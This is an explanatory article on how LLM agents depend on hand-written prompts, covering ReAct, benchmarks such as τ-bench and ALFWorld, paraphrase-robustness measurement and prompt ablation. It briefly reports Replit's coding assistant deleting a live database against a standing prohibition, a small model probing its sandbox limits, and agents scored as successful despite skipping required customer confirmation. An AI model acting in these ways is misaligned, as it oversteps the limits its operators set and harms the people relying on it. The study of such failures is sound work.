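# Brittle hand-written prompts in LLM agents, and how to automate their planning

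## What people write by hand when they build an LLM agent

An LLM agent is a computer program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions and receives their results until it stops. Companies use agents to answer customers, repair software and search the web. People write most of what surrounds the model, including instructions, examples of good work, descriptions of tools, and rules about when to plan and when to give up. These texts and settings are often brittle. If they work for one task, phrasing or model, they can still fail on the next, and someone then has to find new ones by trial and error. Researchers are increasingly trying to automate that search.

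### The model, the prompt and the loop

A language model takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next fragment. A program picks one fragment, appends it to the text and runs the model again, building the reply piece by piece. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Many builders rent a model over the internet and cannot change its weights, so they can only change the text. The *prompt* is all the text the model receives before it acts: instructions, worked examples, tool descriptions and the task.

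A single model call produces one reply, so to build an agent, the programmer calls the model in a loop. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a typical one. Ordinary program code, called the control code, assembles the prompt and the list of tools, calls the model and reads the reply. If the reply contains a tool call, such as a search, the code runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. If the text has grown past a threshold, the code shortens it before calling the model again. The loop ends when the model gives an answer instead of calling another tool. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes this arrangement from a workflow, in which the programmer sets the path in code and the model only fills in the steps.

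### An invented example: changing a flight

Suppose an airline has an agent that changes bookings (the airline and all figures here are invented). The builder writes about a page of instructions, which tell the agent to change flights for any fare except basic economy, to state the price difference and wait for a yes before changing anything, and to transfer the customer to a member of staff if the rules do not cover the request. The builder then adds a past conversation that went well, as a worked example, and descriptions of four tools for looking up a booking, searching for flights, changing a flight and transferring the customer to a person. The builder also sets a limit of 12 steps (calls to the model) per conversation and allows one retry after a failed tool call.

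A customer writes that she wants to move her Friday flight from Denver to Boston to Saturday morning, and gives her booking code. In step 1 the model requests the booking, and the control code returns it: economy, one passenger, 12 March, 210 dollars. Economy fares allow changes, so in step 2 the model searches for flights on the 13th and finds two, one at 8:05 for 245 dollars and one at 10:40 for 230. In step 3 it writes to the customer with both options and the extra cost of each. She picks the later flight and agrees to pay 20 dollars. In step 4 the model calls the tool that changes flights and gives the date as "13 March". The tool rejects the call because it accepts only dates in the form 2027-03-13, which the builder forgot to mention in the tool's description. In step 5 the model uses the error message to correct the format, and its one retry changes the booking. In step 6 it confirms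 the new flight and ends the conversation.

Those six steps make up one *rollout*, the agent's complete attempt at one task. The *trace* is the written record of the agent's thoughts, actions, tool results and errors. The *score* is the rollout's grade, which is 1 if the airline's database ends in the correct state and 0 if not. This rollout scores 1, but without the retry, the same model with the same instructions would have scored 0 because of one missing phrase about dates.

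Suppose also that the airline has kept 200 past requests with known correct outcomes, that the agent gets 120 of them right (an average score of 0.60), and that each rollout costs 10 cents.

### Benchmarks

Researchers compare agents on public collections of tasks with a common way of scoring. Four of these collections appear often in work on automatic improvement.

- *ALFWorld* (2020) is a text game in which an agent types commands to do six kinds of household chore, such as examining a sheet of paper under a desk lamp.
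- Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, made agents serve simulated customers of a shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks) under a written policy, and scored each conversation 0 or 1, mainly by comparing the final database with the one correct end state.
- Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, wrote 466 questions that are simple for people but require web browsing, tools and several steps of reasoning.
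- *Terminal-Bench* (2026) consists, in its version 2.0, of 89 command-line tasks, each with its own computing environment, a human solution and automatic tests.

Hand-written benchmarks also have flaws. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench fixed 28 of the 89 tasks, some of which had instructions that did not match their tests. The leading agent reached 87.4% on the revised benchmark in September 2026, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. τ-bench's scoring rule can give an agent a score of 1 even if it changes an order without asking for the confirmation that the policy requires, as Yao and colleagues point out.

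### The texts and settings that a builder fixes

Instructions give the model knowledge that it cannot work out for itself. In the τ-bench experiments, Yao and colleagues deleted the policy document from the prompt. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the shop tasks, where the rules are close to common sense. The same kind of text can therefore have little effect in one agent and be indispensable in another, and a builder does not learn which by reading it. In larger agents, the instructions are divided into blocks. The prompt in *Agents' Last Exam* has six, which cover the agent's identity, its behavioural rules and guidance on each tool, among other things. Developers typically write these blocks in configuration files.

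Tool descriptions work as instructions to the model. Small changes in how a tool is described or checked alter what the model can accomplish, according to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026). Anthropic's engineers report that they spent more time on the tools of one coding agent than on its overall prompt. Their model kept making mistakes with relative file paths after the agent had moved to another folder. The mistakes stopped when they changed the tool to require absolute paths.

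A *strategy setting* is a choice about how the agent works that the builder fixes in advance. Examples are limits on steps and retries, whether the agent writes a plan before it starts, and reasoning effort, which in many models controls how much text the model produces for its own use before it replies. Raising reasoning effort does not always help. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a comparison of agents across benchmarks, reports that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 22% on the airline tasks of τ-bench with low effort and 18% with high. There were only 50 tasks, so the difference is two tasks and may well be chance, but the expected gain did not appear. Claude Opus 4 scored 44% with and without high effort.

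Builders also choose how many agents to use. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the example of OpAgent, a web-navigation system that divides the work among four roles, including a planner and a summariser. Anthropic advises builders to start simple and add such structure only when it demonstrably improves results.

The *harness* is the prompts, tools, memory, control code and checks around a model that make it an agent. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, divide it into six responsibilities. The harness determines what the model observes, what enters its context, how the loop runs (including stopping rules, retries and delegation), which actions are possible, what the system stores, and how it verifies and repairs the work. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for the code that determines what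 information to store, retrieve and present to the model. The wider sense fits the airline agent better, because its builder could fix the date error by changing the tool description, adding a line of code that converts dates, or allowing more retries.

### What planning means

A plan, in this literature, is a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the planning of LLM agents*, write it as

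$$p = (a_0, a_1, \ldots, a_t) = \text{plan}(E, g; \Theta, \mathcal{P}),$$

where $E$ is the environment, $g$ the goal, $\Theta$ the model's weights and $\mathcal{P}$ the prompts. The prompts stand beside the weights as an input, so a builder who rewrites the instructions can get a different plan from an unchanged model.

An agent can plan all its actions at the start or decide on them one at a time. *Large Language Models for Planning* (Cao, Men and colleagues, 2025) calls the first approach open-loop planning, in which the model chooses all the actions $a_0$ to $a_{n-1}$ from the starting state $s_0$ alone. In closed-loop planning, the model chooses each action $a_i$ based on all the states so far, $s_0$ to $s_i$.

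Suppose the airline's customer holds a basic economy ticket. An agent that planned everything first has "search, offer, change" on its list, and the lookup in step 1 makes that list useless. The rollout fails unless something revises the plan. An agent that decides step by step reads the fare, finds the rule and explains it. On long jobs, however, planning first can work better. Huang and colleagues note that a plan made at the start keeps the sub-tasks tied to the original request, whereas a step-by-step agent with a very long trace may drift from its goal. Some agents therefore write a plan and revise it as results come in.

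A third option is for a person to write the plan. *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems* (Sypherd, 2024) recommends this when the task is always the same, on the grounds that language models plan poorly. That judgment is based on models from 2024 and earlier and is now dated. Writing plans by hand is still common, but like a hand-written prompt, such a plan may not suit the next task. Speed also affects the choice. τ-bench leaves elaborate planning methods out of its tests partly because a customer waiting for an answer might not sit through them.

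### ReAct, the standard hand-written strategy

The best-known way of deciding step by step is ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) starts from an agent that can only act and adds one kind of action, writing a sentence called a thought. A thought changes nothing in the outside world and returns no result, but it stays in the text that the model reads at the next step. It can split the goal into parts, extract a fact from a search result, note that a sub-task is done, or propose another search after a failed one. In the airline rollout, "economy fares allow changes, so search for Saturday flights" would be a thought between steps 1 and 2.

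People convey the strategy to the model by writing examples. For questions that need several Wikipedia pages, Yao and colleagues took six training questions and wrote a full solution to each, alternating thoughts, actions and observations. For ALFWorld, they wrote three solutions per type of chore, with thoughts only where they seemed useful. They also set step limits by hand, seven for the Wikipedia questions and five for a fact-checking task, because more steps brought no improvement. These limits would be far too low for ALFWorld, where a game can take even an expert program more than 50 steps.

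Thoughts helped on ALFWorld. With Google's PaLM-540B, the best ReAct prompt solved 71% of 134 unseen games, while the best prompt built from the same solutions without thoughts solved 45%. But the six ReAct prompts averaged 57%, and the worst solved 48%. They differed only in which two of the three written solutions they contained and in what order. On the Wikipedia questions, ReAct scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% of a prompt that asked for reasoning without searches.

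The ReAct pattern is still in use, although *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes its success to the similarity between the written examples and the test tasks. For Terminal-Bench, *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) started from the benchmark's official agent, a ReAct-style loop that sends keystrokes to a terminal. With GPT-5.5 as its model, this agent solved 21 of 36 development tasks.

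### The optimisation problem

An automatic method needs the builder's job in a form that a program can work on. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a system $\Phi$ as a set of modules that control code $C$ joins together. Each module $i$ is a language model with a prompt $\pi_i$ and weights $\theta_i$. The airline agent has one module; OpAgent, with a module for each role, would have four. Write $\Pi$ for all the prompts together and $\Theta$ for all the weights. A task is a pair $(x, m)$, in which $x$ is the input and $m$ is what the grader needs to know. For the airline, $x$ is the customer's request and $m$ the booking that ought to result. The scoring function $\mu$ compares the system's output with $m$ and returns a number from 0 to 1. The aim is then

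$$\langle \Pi^*, \Theta^* \rangle = \arg\max_{\Pi,\,\Theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\mu(\Phi(x;\Pi,\Theta),\,m)\big] \quad \text{with at most } B \text{ rollouts.}$$

The goal is to find the prompts and weights with the highest expected score over the distribution $\mathcal{T}$ of tasks that the agent will meet, using at most $B$ rollouts in the search. Because those tasks are in the future, the airline can only estimate the expected score from its 200 past requests.

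The budget $B$ limits how many prompts the airline can test. If it spends 100 dollars on 1,000 rollouts and tries each candidate prompt on 50 requests, it can test 20 prompts. A page of instructions might have a hundred plausible edits, so the airline could not test them all, even one at a time.

This formula holds the control code $C$ fixed and leaves out anything the agent learns while in use. A more general version lets $C$ vary too and adds a store $K$ of lessons from earlier rollouts, which the harness can copy into the model's context. We can then change four things, and changing any one of them can fix the date error in the airline example.

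| What changes | Symbol | Remedy for the date error |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | $\Pi$ | State the date format in the tool description |
| Procedure | $C$ and the strategy settings | Allow a second retry, or convert dates in code |
| Stored experience | $K$ | Save a note after the first failure and show it in later conversations |
| Weights | $\Theta$ | Train the model until it writes dates in that form unprompted |

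Prompt optimisers work on the first row. They are programs that propose new prompts, test them on tasks and keep the better ones. The last row usually means reinforcement learning (RL), which changes the weights so that rollouts with high scores become more likely. RL typically needs tens of thousands of rollouts to fit a new task, according to Agrawal and colleagues, who gave it 24,000 in their comparison. At the airline's price, 24,000 rollouts would cost 2,400 dollars, not counting the cost of training, and the airline would need a model whose weights it can change.

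## Measuring how much an agent depends on its exact wording

The airline's agent gets 120 of its 200 past requests right, but the builder has tested it only on the customers' original wording. To measure how much the result depends on that wording, the builder can reword every request without changing its meaning, run the agent several times on both versions, and compare the success rates. An agent that does equally well on both has high *prompt robustness*.

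Researchers began measuring how much models depend on the exact form of a prompt before agents were common. FormatSpread (Sclar and colleagues, 2023) changed only the separators, capitalization and spacing in prompts that asked for a single answer. Accuracy differed by as much as 76 points between formats with the same meaning, according to the summary in Sadrieh's *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). That is an extreme case from older models, and it does not carry over directly to agents. A misreading in step 1 can make every later step wrong, but an agent also sees the results of its actions and can correct itself.

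### The paraphrase test

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set out a procedure that a builder can copy.

1. Ask a language model for several rewordings of each task, with the instruction to keep all the information. The Princeton team took five per task from GPT-4o and stored them, so that every agent faced the same ones.
2. Run the agent on the original tasks and on the rewordings, with the same tools and settings.
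3. Divide the success rate on the rewordings by the success rate on the originals, and cap the result at 1:

$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{para}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\, 1\right)$$

The team defined four strengths of rewording. The mildest swaps synonyms or turns active sentences into passive ones, and stronger versions reorder the information or rewrite it as casual speech. The main results use a "naturalistic" version with typos, abbreviations and fragments. For the airline, this version might produce "hi need to move my fri flight to sat morning pls".

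Someone should read a sample of the rewordings, because a model does not always preserve the meaning. In one of the team's examples, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewording mentions France and asks directly about Paris, which removes two of the agent's reasoning steps.

A robustness of 0.8 means that the agent loses a fifth of its successes when the wording changes. The cap hides any improvement from rewording. If the originals succeed 50% of the time and the rewordings 60%, robustness is 1, and the builder misses a clear sign that the original wording is poor. The cap also lowers the average measured robustness when wording has no effect, because chance puts the reworded rate above the original about half the time and below it the other half, and the formula counts only the drops. With 100 rollouts on each side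 and a true success rate of 80%, a perfectly robust agent would score about 0.97 on average. Robustness also doesn't reflect how often the agent succeeds, so an agent that solves 5% of tasks with either wording gets a 1. Reporting both success rates and the uncapped ratio is therefore safer.

### Separating wording from luck

An agent can fail a request that it handled a minute earlier, with no change in the text. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each text fragment, to zero where possible. Outcomes still varied between runs, which they attribute to causes such as rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the provider's servers. They measure consistency on task $t$ as $(2\hat p_t - 1)^2$, where $\hat p_t$ is the success rate over five runs, and average over tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails gets 1, and one that succeeds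 three times in five gets 0.04. The average was low for all the models they tested.

A gap between two wordings therefore means something only if it is larger than luck would produce. Suppose a rollout succeeds with probability $p$, so that its score $y$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Because $y^2 = y$, the mean of $y^2$ is also $p$, and the variance of $y$ is $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent rollouts divides the variance by $n$. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured success rate and the true one, is the square root of the result:

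$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If an agent succeeds on 80 of 100 originals and 64 of 100 rewordings, its robustness is $0.64/0.80 = 0.8$. The standard errors of the two success rates are $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/100} = 0.040$ and $\sqrt{0.64 \times 0.36/100} = 0.048$. Variances of independent measurements add, so the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{0.040^2 + 0.048^2} \approx 0.062$. The gap of 0.16 is about 2.6 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one that large about 1% of the time. The robustness estimate is still rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.67 to 0.95. With 25 rollouts on each side and the same success rates, the gap would be only 1.3 standard errors, too small to rule out chance.

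The formula assumes independent rollouts, but repeated runs of one task are not independent, because an easy task may succeed every time. The simplest remedy is to compare success rates within each task. Let $d_t$ be the success rate on the original wording of task $t$ minus the success rate on its rewordings. The wording effect is the average of the $d_t$ over all $T$ tasks, and its standard error is $s_d/\sqrt{T}$, where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the $d_t$. The task's difficulty cancels out, and the spread of the $d_t$ reflects both random variation between runs and differences in how sensitive tasks are to wording.

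The airline could run each of its 200 requests five times as written and once in each of five rewordings, for a total of 2,000 rollouts costing 200 dollars. At a success rate near 0.60, the independent-rollout formula gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points for the difference in success rate between the original and reworded requests. The test would therefore clearly show a loss of 10 points, but not a loss of 3.

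Neither formula accounts for changes in the model service. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, put ten models in simulated public offices with instructions as open as "Do what you want." When they later repeated one condition with the same prompt and the same 15 random seeds, the share of runs in which Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, produced a file or set itself a task rose from 53% to 100%. Chance rarely produces a gap that large with 15 runs, so something else probably changed between the batches. If the second batch had used a new prompt, a reader would have attributed the rise to the wording. A builder can guard against this by alternating original and reworded tasks in the same session.

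### What the Princeton team found

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from early 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo) to May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). The team ran every model on 165 GAIA questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. Each benchmark had one harness, and GAIA's was a ReAct-style loop. Every model attempted every original task five times.

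To compare wording with other disturbances, the team computed the same capped ratio for two more tests. In the fault test, tool calls timed out or returned errors. In the environment test, the tools returned the same data in another form, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00", or with renamed fields. On both tests, most models scored close to 1 on τ-bench and stayed high on GAIA. Robustness to rewording varied far more between models. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench when customers wrote casually, but on GAIA the accuracy of several models fell markedly with the same kind of rewording.

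Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to how much freedom each task leaves the agent. An airline request leads to a small set of valid tool calls however the customer phrases it. In GAIA, reading a question slightly differently can lead the agent to a different web search, and each later step builds on what that search returned. The τ-bench test may also be gentler because the agent never reads the reworded task itself. It sees only the messages of a simulated customer, and the language model playing the customer may smooth out the wording.

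The fault test is mild, which weakens the contrast between faults and wording. It injects an error into 20% of calls, but in the published pseudocode the test program retries each failed call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail in $0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 10.5\%$ of cases, so only about 2% of calls end in a lasting fault. The team also notes that its environment test leaves out many changes that agents meet in use, such as new versions of a tool's interface. The safer conclusion is that leading agents handle mild technical problems well and that rewording still separates good agents from bad ones.

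Newer models improved only modestly on the rewording test. Overall reliability, which includes robustness as one of three parts, rose slightly over 24 months while accuracy climbed steadily. Rabanser and colleagues grant that perfect accuracy would settle the matter, since an agent that solves every task in every wording has a robustness of 1. But they point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep making the tasks harder. The study ends in May 2026, so it does not show how close the flagship models released since then have come to perfect accuracy.

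### Agents that depend on single words

A sharper version of the test changes one part of the instruction at a time. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) reworded each of 226 instructions from ALFWorld, the text game of household chores, in 29 ways, producing 6,554 new instructions. Some rewordings changed how the request was phrased ("could you put a book in sidetable?"), some added a word to the object ("hardcover book"), and some replaced the object's name ("novel", "end table"). The team tested five models with ReAct prompts, and small models trained on the game with one of four reinforcement learning algorithms.

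Every agent lost between 21% and 52% of its original success rate on the reworded instructions, which corresponds to a robustness between 0.48 and 0.79. The prompted model that lost least, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3, fell from 80.7% to 63.8%. The best of the trained agents fell from 95.8% to 61.8%. It had beaten one prompted model by almost 14 points on the original wording, but was barely ahead of it on the rewordings. The ranking of the agents also changed. One 7-billion-parameter agent led another by 10 points on the original instructions but trailed it by a point on the rewordings.

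Most of the trained agents' performance loss came from new names for objects, while extra words around the original name did little harm. The agents had been trained on one fixed set of sentence templates. They could still recognize the synonyms, since the 7-billion-parameter models matched a synonym to the game's own label almost 80% of the time when given the full list of labels. But in the game, when a target object was in view, the trained agents took it over 90% of the time under its original name and only 20% to 56% of the time under a synonym.

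Such a synonym may do more than reword the task. If an agent is told to fetch a novel and sees a "book", it cannot be sure that no better match lies in an unopened drawer. The original instructions use the game's exact labels, so the agent does not face this decision. But real customers do not know a system's internal labels, so the harder version is closer to actual use.

### Open-ended work and simulated people

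Open instructions often have no correct result to compare against, but the builder can still check whether behaviour changes with the wording. Kozachek and Srivastava reworded their prompts for two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, in four scenarios with ten runs for each combination. The kind of output stayed the same, in that Llama's files were always generic filler and the files Qwen wrote agreed with the office's records. However, how often each behaviour occurred depended heavily on the wording. In the education scenario, 60% of Qwen's runs under the original prompt included a statement that it needed an instruction, compared with none under one rewording and all under another.

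Some of these results fall within the range produced by repeating the identical prompt. In the city-government scenario, Llama's rate of producing something rose from 53% to between 80% and 100% under two rewordings, but it also reached 100% when the original prompt was repeated. The Qwen result is harder to attribute to chance, because it changed from 0 runs out of 10 to 10 out of 10. In an empty test environment, one of the two models probed the limits of its sandbox about three times per run under some wordings and almost never under others, so an auditor checking for misbehaviour with a single wording could get either result.

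Other evidence suggests that a prompt's content can matter more than its wording. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, had models play the participants in published psychology experiments. Their score estimates the probability that the simulated and human data support the same conclusion. They wrote three versions of a prompt describing a participant, with the same facts in different words and layouts. They also compared four agent designs, ranging from no description of the participant to a full life story.

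| Model | Simulated experiment | Range across 3 wordings | Range across 4 designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | Guessing quantities after seeing a number | 2.4 points | 3.2 points |
| Mistral Nemo | Comfort with campus drinking | 6.0 points | 13.0 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Guessing quantities after seeing a number | 1.3 points | 8.1 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Comfort with campus drinking | 13.3 points | 24.4 points |

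Design mattered more in all four rows, but the comparison slightly favours that result. The gap between the highest and lowest of four numbers tends to be about a fifth larger than the gap among three, even if all of them come from the same source. That could account for much of the difference in the top row, though not in the other three. A loss of 13 points from wording alone is also large. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), an earlier paper by the same group with the same models and experiments, found that wording moved the score by at most 8.8 points and design by more than 32. Rewording the materials of two experiments in that paper produced changes of at most 5.2 points. Because one team produced both papers on one benchmark, they count as a single piece of evidence.

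### What one ratio leaves out

Rewording a prompt can change individual results without changing the average. Sadrieh measured four models on tasks that need a single answer. On average, 54% of the variation in the results for individual examples came from the interaction between the phrasing and the example. A single phrasing was rarely the best or worst for every example. Suppose that after a rewording, 20 of the airline's 200 requests that used to succeed now fail, and 20 that used to fail now succeed. The success rate is 0.60 both times and the robustness is 1, yet 40 customers get a different outcome. A builder can catch this by counting the tasks whose result changes under rewording and comparing that count with the number that change when the agent runs again with the same wording.

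Prompts that produce better answers may also be less sensitive to rewording. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, produced 11 versions of each of 12,000 instructions, then had one model answer them and another grade the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with a higher average grade varied less across their versions, and the stable ones more often contained technical terms and explicit commands. This is partly because grades near 100 have little room to vary. Some versions also added irrelevant background or vague qualifiers, so they did not all ask for the same thing. The study covers only single answers, and its advice for agents is untested.

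In daily use, sensitivity to wording looks like random unreliability. The agent passes the builder's tests, because the builder writes requests in a familiar style, and then fails when a customer asks to "end my plan" instead of to cancel a subscription. Users may learn by trial which phrases work. Sensitivity to wording is more serious when the instruction is a prohibition. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. They suggest that a paraphrase test would have shown whether the agent obeyed the prohibition when it was reworded, but they rely on the description of the incident and did not rerun it.

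The Princeton and ALFWorld tests reword only the user's request. The builder's instructions, tool descriptions and worked examples stay fixed, so an agent can pass while depending heavily on a phrase in any of them. Those texts can be reworded and tested in the same way, as Liu and colleagues did with participant descriptions. Rewording does not test for new kinds of task, other strategy settings or a replacement model, which can make an old prompt fail without any change in its wording.

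The ratio also doesn't show why an agent fails. Kim and colleagues found the reason for their agents' failures only by checking, step by step, whether the object was in view when the agent passed it by. They fixed the problem without changing the model or its training. A short program compares the unfamiliar noun with the labels the agent has seen so far and, once it is confident enough of a match, replaces the noun in the instruction with that label. This raised the best trained agent from 61.8% to 77.4% on the reworded chores.

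## Finding out why a prompt fails on other tasks

Suppose the airline starts sending lost-baggage claims to its flight-change agent, which gets only 30% of them right, against 60% for flight changes (both figures are invented). The instructions, worked example, 12-step limit and single retry haven't changed, and any of them could be the cause. The builder can find out which by *ablation*, which means changing or removing only one part of the agent, running the same tasks again and comparing the scores.

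### How to run an ablation

The simplest ablation deletes a part, but deletion also shortens the prompt and may change the form of the model's replies. A *placebo* avoids this by replacing the part with text of the same kind that contains no information about the task. If the score does not drop, the content of the original text was not what helped. For the baggage claims, the builder might swap the flight-change example for a baggage example in one run and raise the step limit to 24 in another. On 100 claims at 10 cents a rollout, each variant costs 10 dollars.

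If each task runs once per variant, only the tasks whose result changes are informative. Let $b$ be the number of tasks that the original solves and the variant fails, and $c$ the number that the variant solves and the original fails. If the change has no effect, each of these $b+c$ tasks is equally likely to fall on either side. It then adds $+1$ or $-1$ to the difference $b-c$, with mean 0 and variance 1, so the standard deviation of the difference is $\sqrt{b+c}$. The gap in standard deviations is

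$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

Chance alone seldom produces a $z$ above 2 or below -2. A variant that loses 20 tasks and gains 5 has a $z$ of 3, while one that loses 8 and gains 5 has a $z$ of 0.8, which is weak evidence of a real difference.

If a builder ablates 20 lines that have no effect, about one of them is likely to pass this test by luck, so a line that seems to matter is worth testing again on new tasks. Changing one part at a time also misses parts that duplicate each other. If the instructions and a tool description both state the date format, the date error returns only when both are deleted.

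The result of an ablation on one agent may not hold for another. *AlphaDiana* (2026) removed the tool descriptions and related instructions from two harnesses, ZeroClaw and OpenCode, and tested each with two models on two sets of exam questions. Average accuracy fell in three of four cases for ZeroClaw and rose in three of four for OpenCode. The ablation also took away the tools themselves, so these changes can't be attributed to the text alone. The result can also depend on how success is scored. On 30 competition mathematics problems with four attempts each, OpenCode with the Kimi model got 116 of 120 attempts right without the tool descriptions and 104 with them. But it solved all 30 problems at least once with the descriptions, and only 29 without them.

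### Taking ReAct apart

The best-known ablation of an agent prompt tests ReAct, the pattern in which the model alternates written thoughts with actions. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) introduced the study, and the journal version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), extended it. The researchers, at Arizona State University, started from the original ReAct prompts for ALFWorld, which show the model two solved games of the same type of chore as the test game. They edited only these two examples. The GPT-3.5 models played 134 games, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played 60.

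Some edits changed the thoughts in the prompt's examples. One version gathered all of an example's thoughts into a single plan at the start. A placebo version replaced the thoughts with advice to take a deep breath and work step by step. Another version reversed the order of the sentences inside each thought, and a baseline had no thoughts. The success rates are percentages from the journal version of the paper.

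| Model | Original ReAct | Thoughts at the start | Placebo thoughts | Reversed thoughts | No thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 28.3 | 34.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 44.0 |
| GPT-4 (version 0314) | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 30.0 | not reported |
| GPT-4 (version 0613) | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 | 70.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 43.3 |

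Moving the thoughts to the start helped every GPT model. The older GPT-4 went from 23.3% to 43.3% (14 to 26 of 60 games), a gap of about 2.4 standard errors. The newer GPT-4 did best with no thoughts, at 70.0% against 26.7%, a gap far too large to be chance. Alternating thoughts with actions therefore hurt these models. Claude 3 Opus, however, scored highest with the original prompt.

The placebo results are more mixed than the paper's claim, made in both versions, that placebo thoughts perform comparably to real ones. In the 2024 version, the placebo matched or beat the original for two of the four models and lowered GPT-3.5 Instruct's score by less than 4 points. The journal version gives GPT-3.5 Instruct a higher starting score (50.7% instead of 44.7%), and the loss becomes almost 10 points. Claude 3 Opus fell from 56.6% to 30.0%, about three standard errors and the clearest effect on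 any model, so at least one model did depend on the content of its example thoughts.

The uncertainty is also larger than reported for the models that played 60 games, because the paper's 95% confidence intervals all have the width that 100 games would give. For GPT-4's 43.3%, the paper gives a range of about 34% to 53%, but the range for 60 games is about 31% to 56%.

### Examples that resemble the task

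Other edits made the examples less like the test game. In one, the researchers replaced 36 names of objects and places in the examples with synonyms, such as "oven" for "microwave" and "cupboard" for "cabinet", but left the names in the game unchanged. In others, they took one or both examples from a different type of chore, or gave one example of each of the six types.

| Model | Original examples | Synonyms | One from another chore | Both from another chore | One of each type |
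|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6 | 1.6 | 28.3 | 1.6 | 32.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 50.7 | 47.6 | 17.9 | 5.2 | prompt too long |
| GPT-4 (version 0314) | 23.3 | 13.3 | 16.6 | 0 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4 (version 0613) | 26.7 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 3.3 | 23.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 6.6 | 50.0 |

When both examples came from another chore, every model scored between 0 and 6.6%. None of the edits to the thoughts lowered scores as much. One matching example was enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, but not for GPT-3.5 Instruct, whose score fell by almost 33 points. Adding five examples from other chores did little harm when the matching example came last, just before the test game.

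Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the models mostly copy, finding the example that looks most like the task and reproducing its steps with new nouns. Three results support this. The models wrote thoughts only if the examples contained thoughts. GPT-3.5 Instruct followed 40% of its thoughts with an action that the game rejected, so the thoughts were not guiding its actions well. Its success rate also fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to put one object somewhere but the task was to put two objects there.

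A less damning explanation is that the examples supply facts the model lacks. The researchers argue that skill should carry over because the types of chore share up to 80% of their actions. But the remaining actions are what distinguish heating an egg from cleaning it, and a model that has never seen the game's command for heating has to guess it. This could explain much of the collapse, but it cannot easily explain the result on the two-object task, which needs no new command. Either explanation supports giving an agent of this kind an example of the right type of chore.

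The same study also ran the edits on WebShop, a simulated shop where the agent must find a product that fits a request. The ReAct prompt succeeded in 1% to 7% of cases, against the 40% that the original ReAct paper reported with another model. The researchers blame the poor match between the examples and their randomly drawn requests. That may be right, but when an agent almost never succeeds, an ablation can hardly lower its success rate, so the WebShop figures add little.

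### The burden of writing examples, and whether newer models need them

If agents need an example for each type of task, someone has to write all of those examples. ALFWorld has six types of chore, but an airline may have 40 kinds of request, and a new one whenever it changes its policies. Bhambri and colleagues call this an undue burden on prompt writers and doubt that the approach can scale.

A defender of ReAct could argue that examples should be specific because they are meant to show how to do a particular kind of task. *Improving Large Language Model Planning with Action Sequence Similarity* (2025), for example, selects examples whose action sequences are similar to the one the new task needs, because tasks with similar descriptions can require different plans. For the airline, a request to correct a misspelled name would need an example with the same steps (look up, confirm, change),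 even if that example is about a flight. Automatic selection saves the builder from matching examples by hand, but it still needs a set of solved tasks to choose from.

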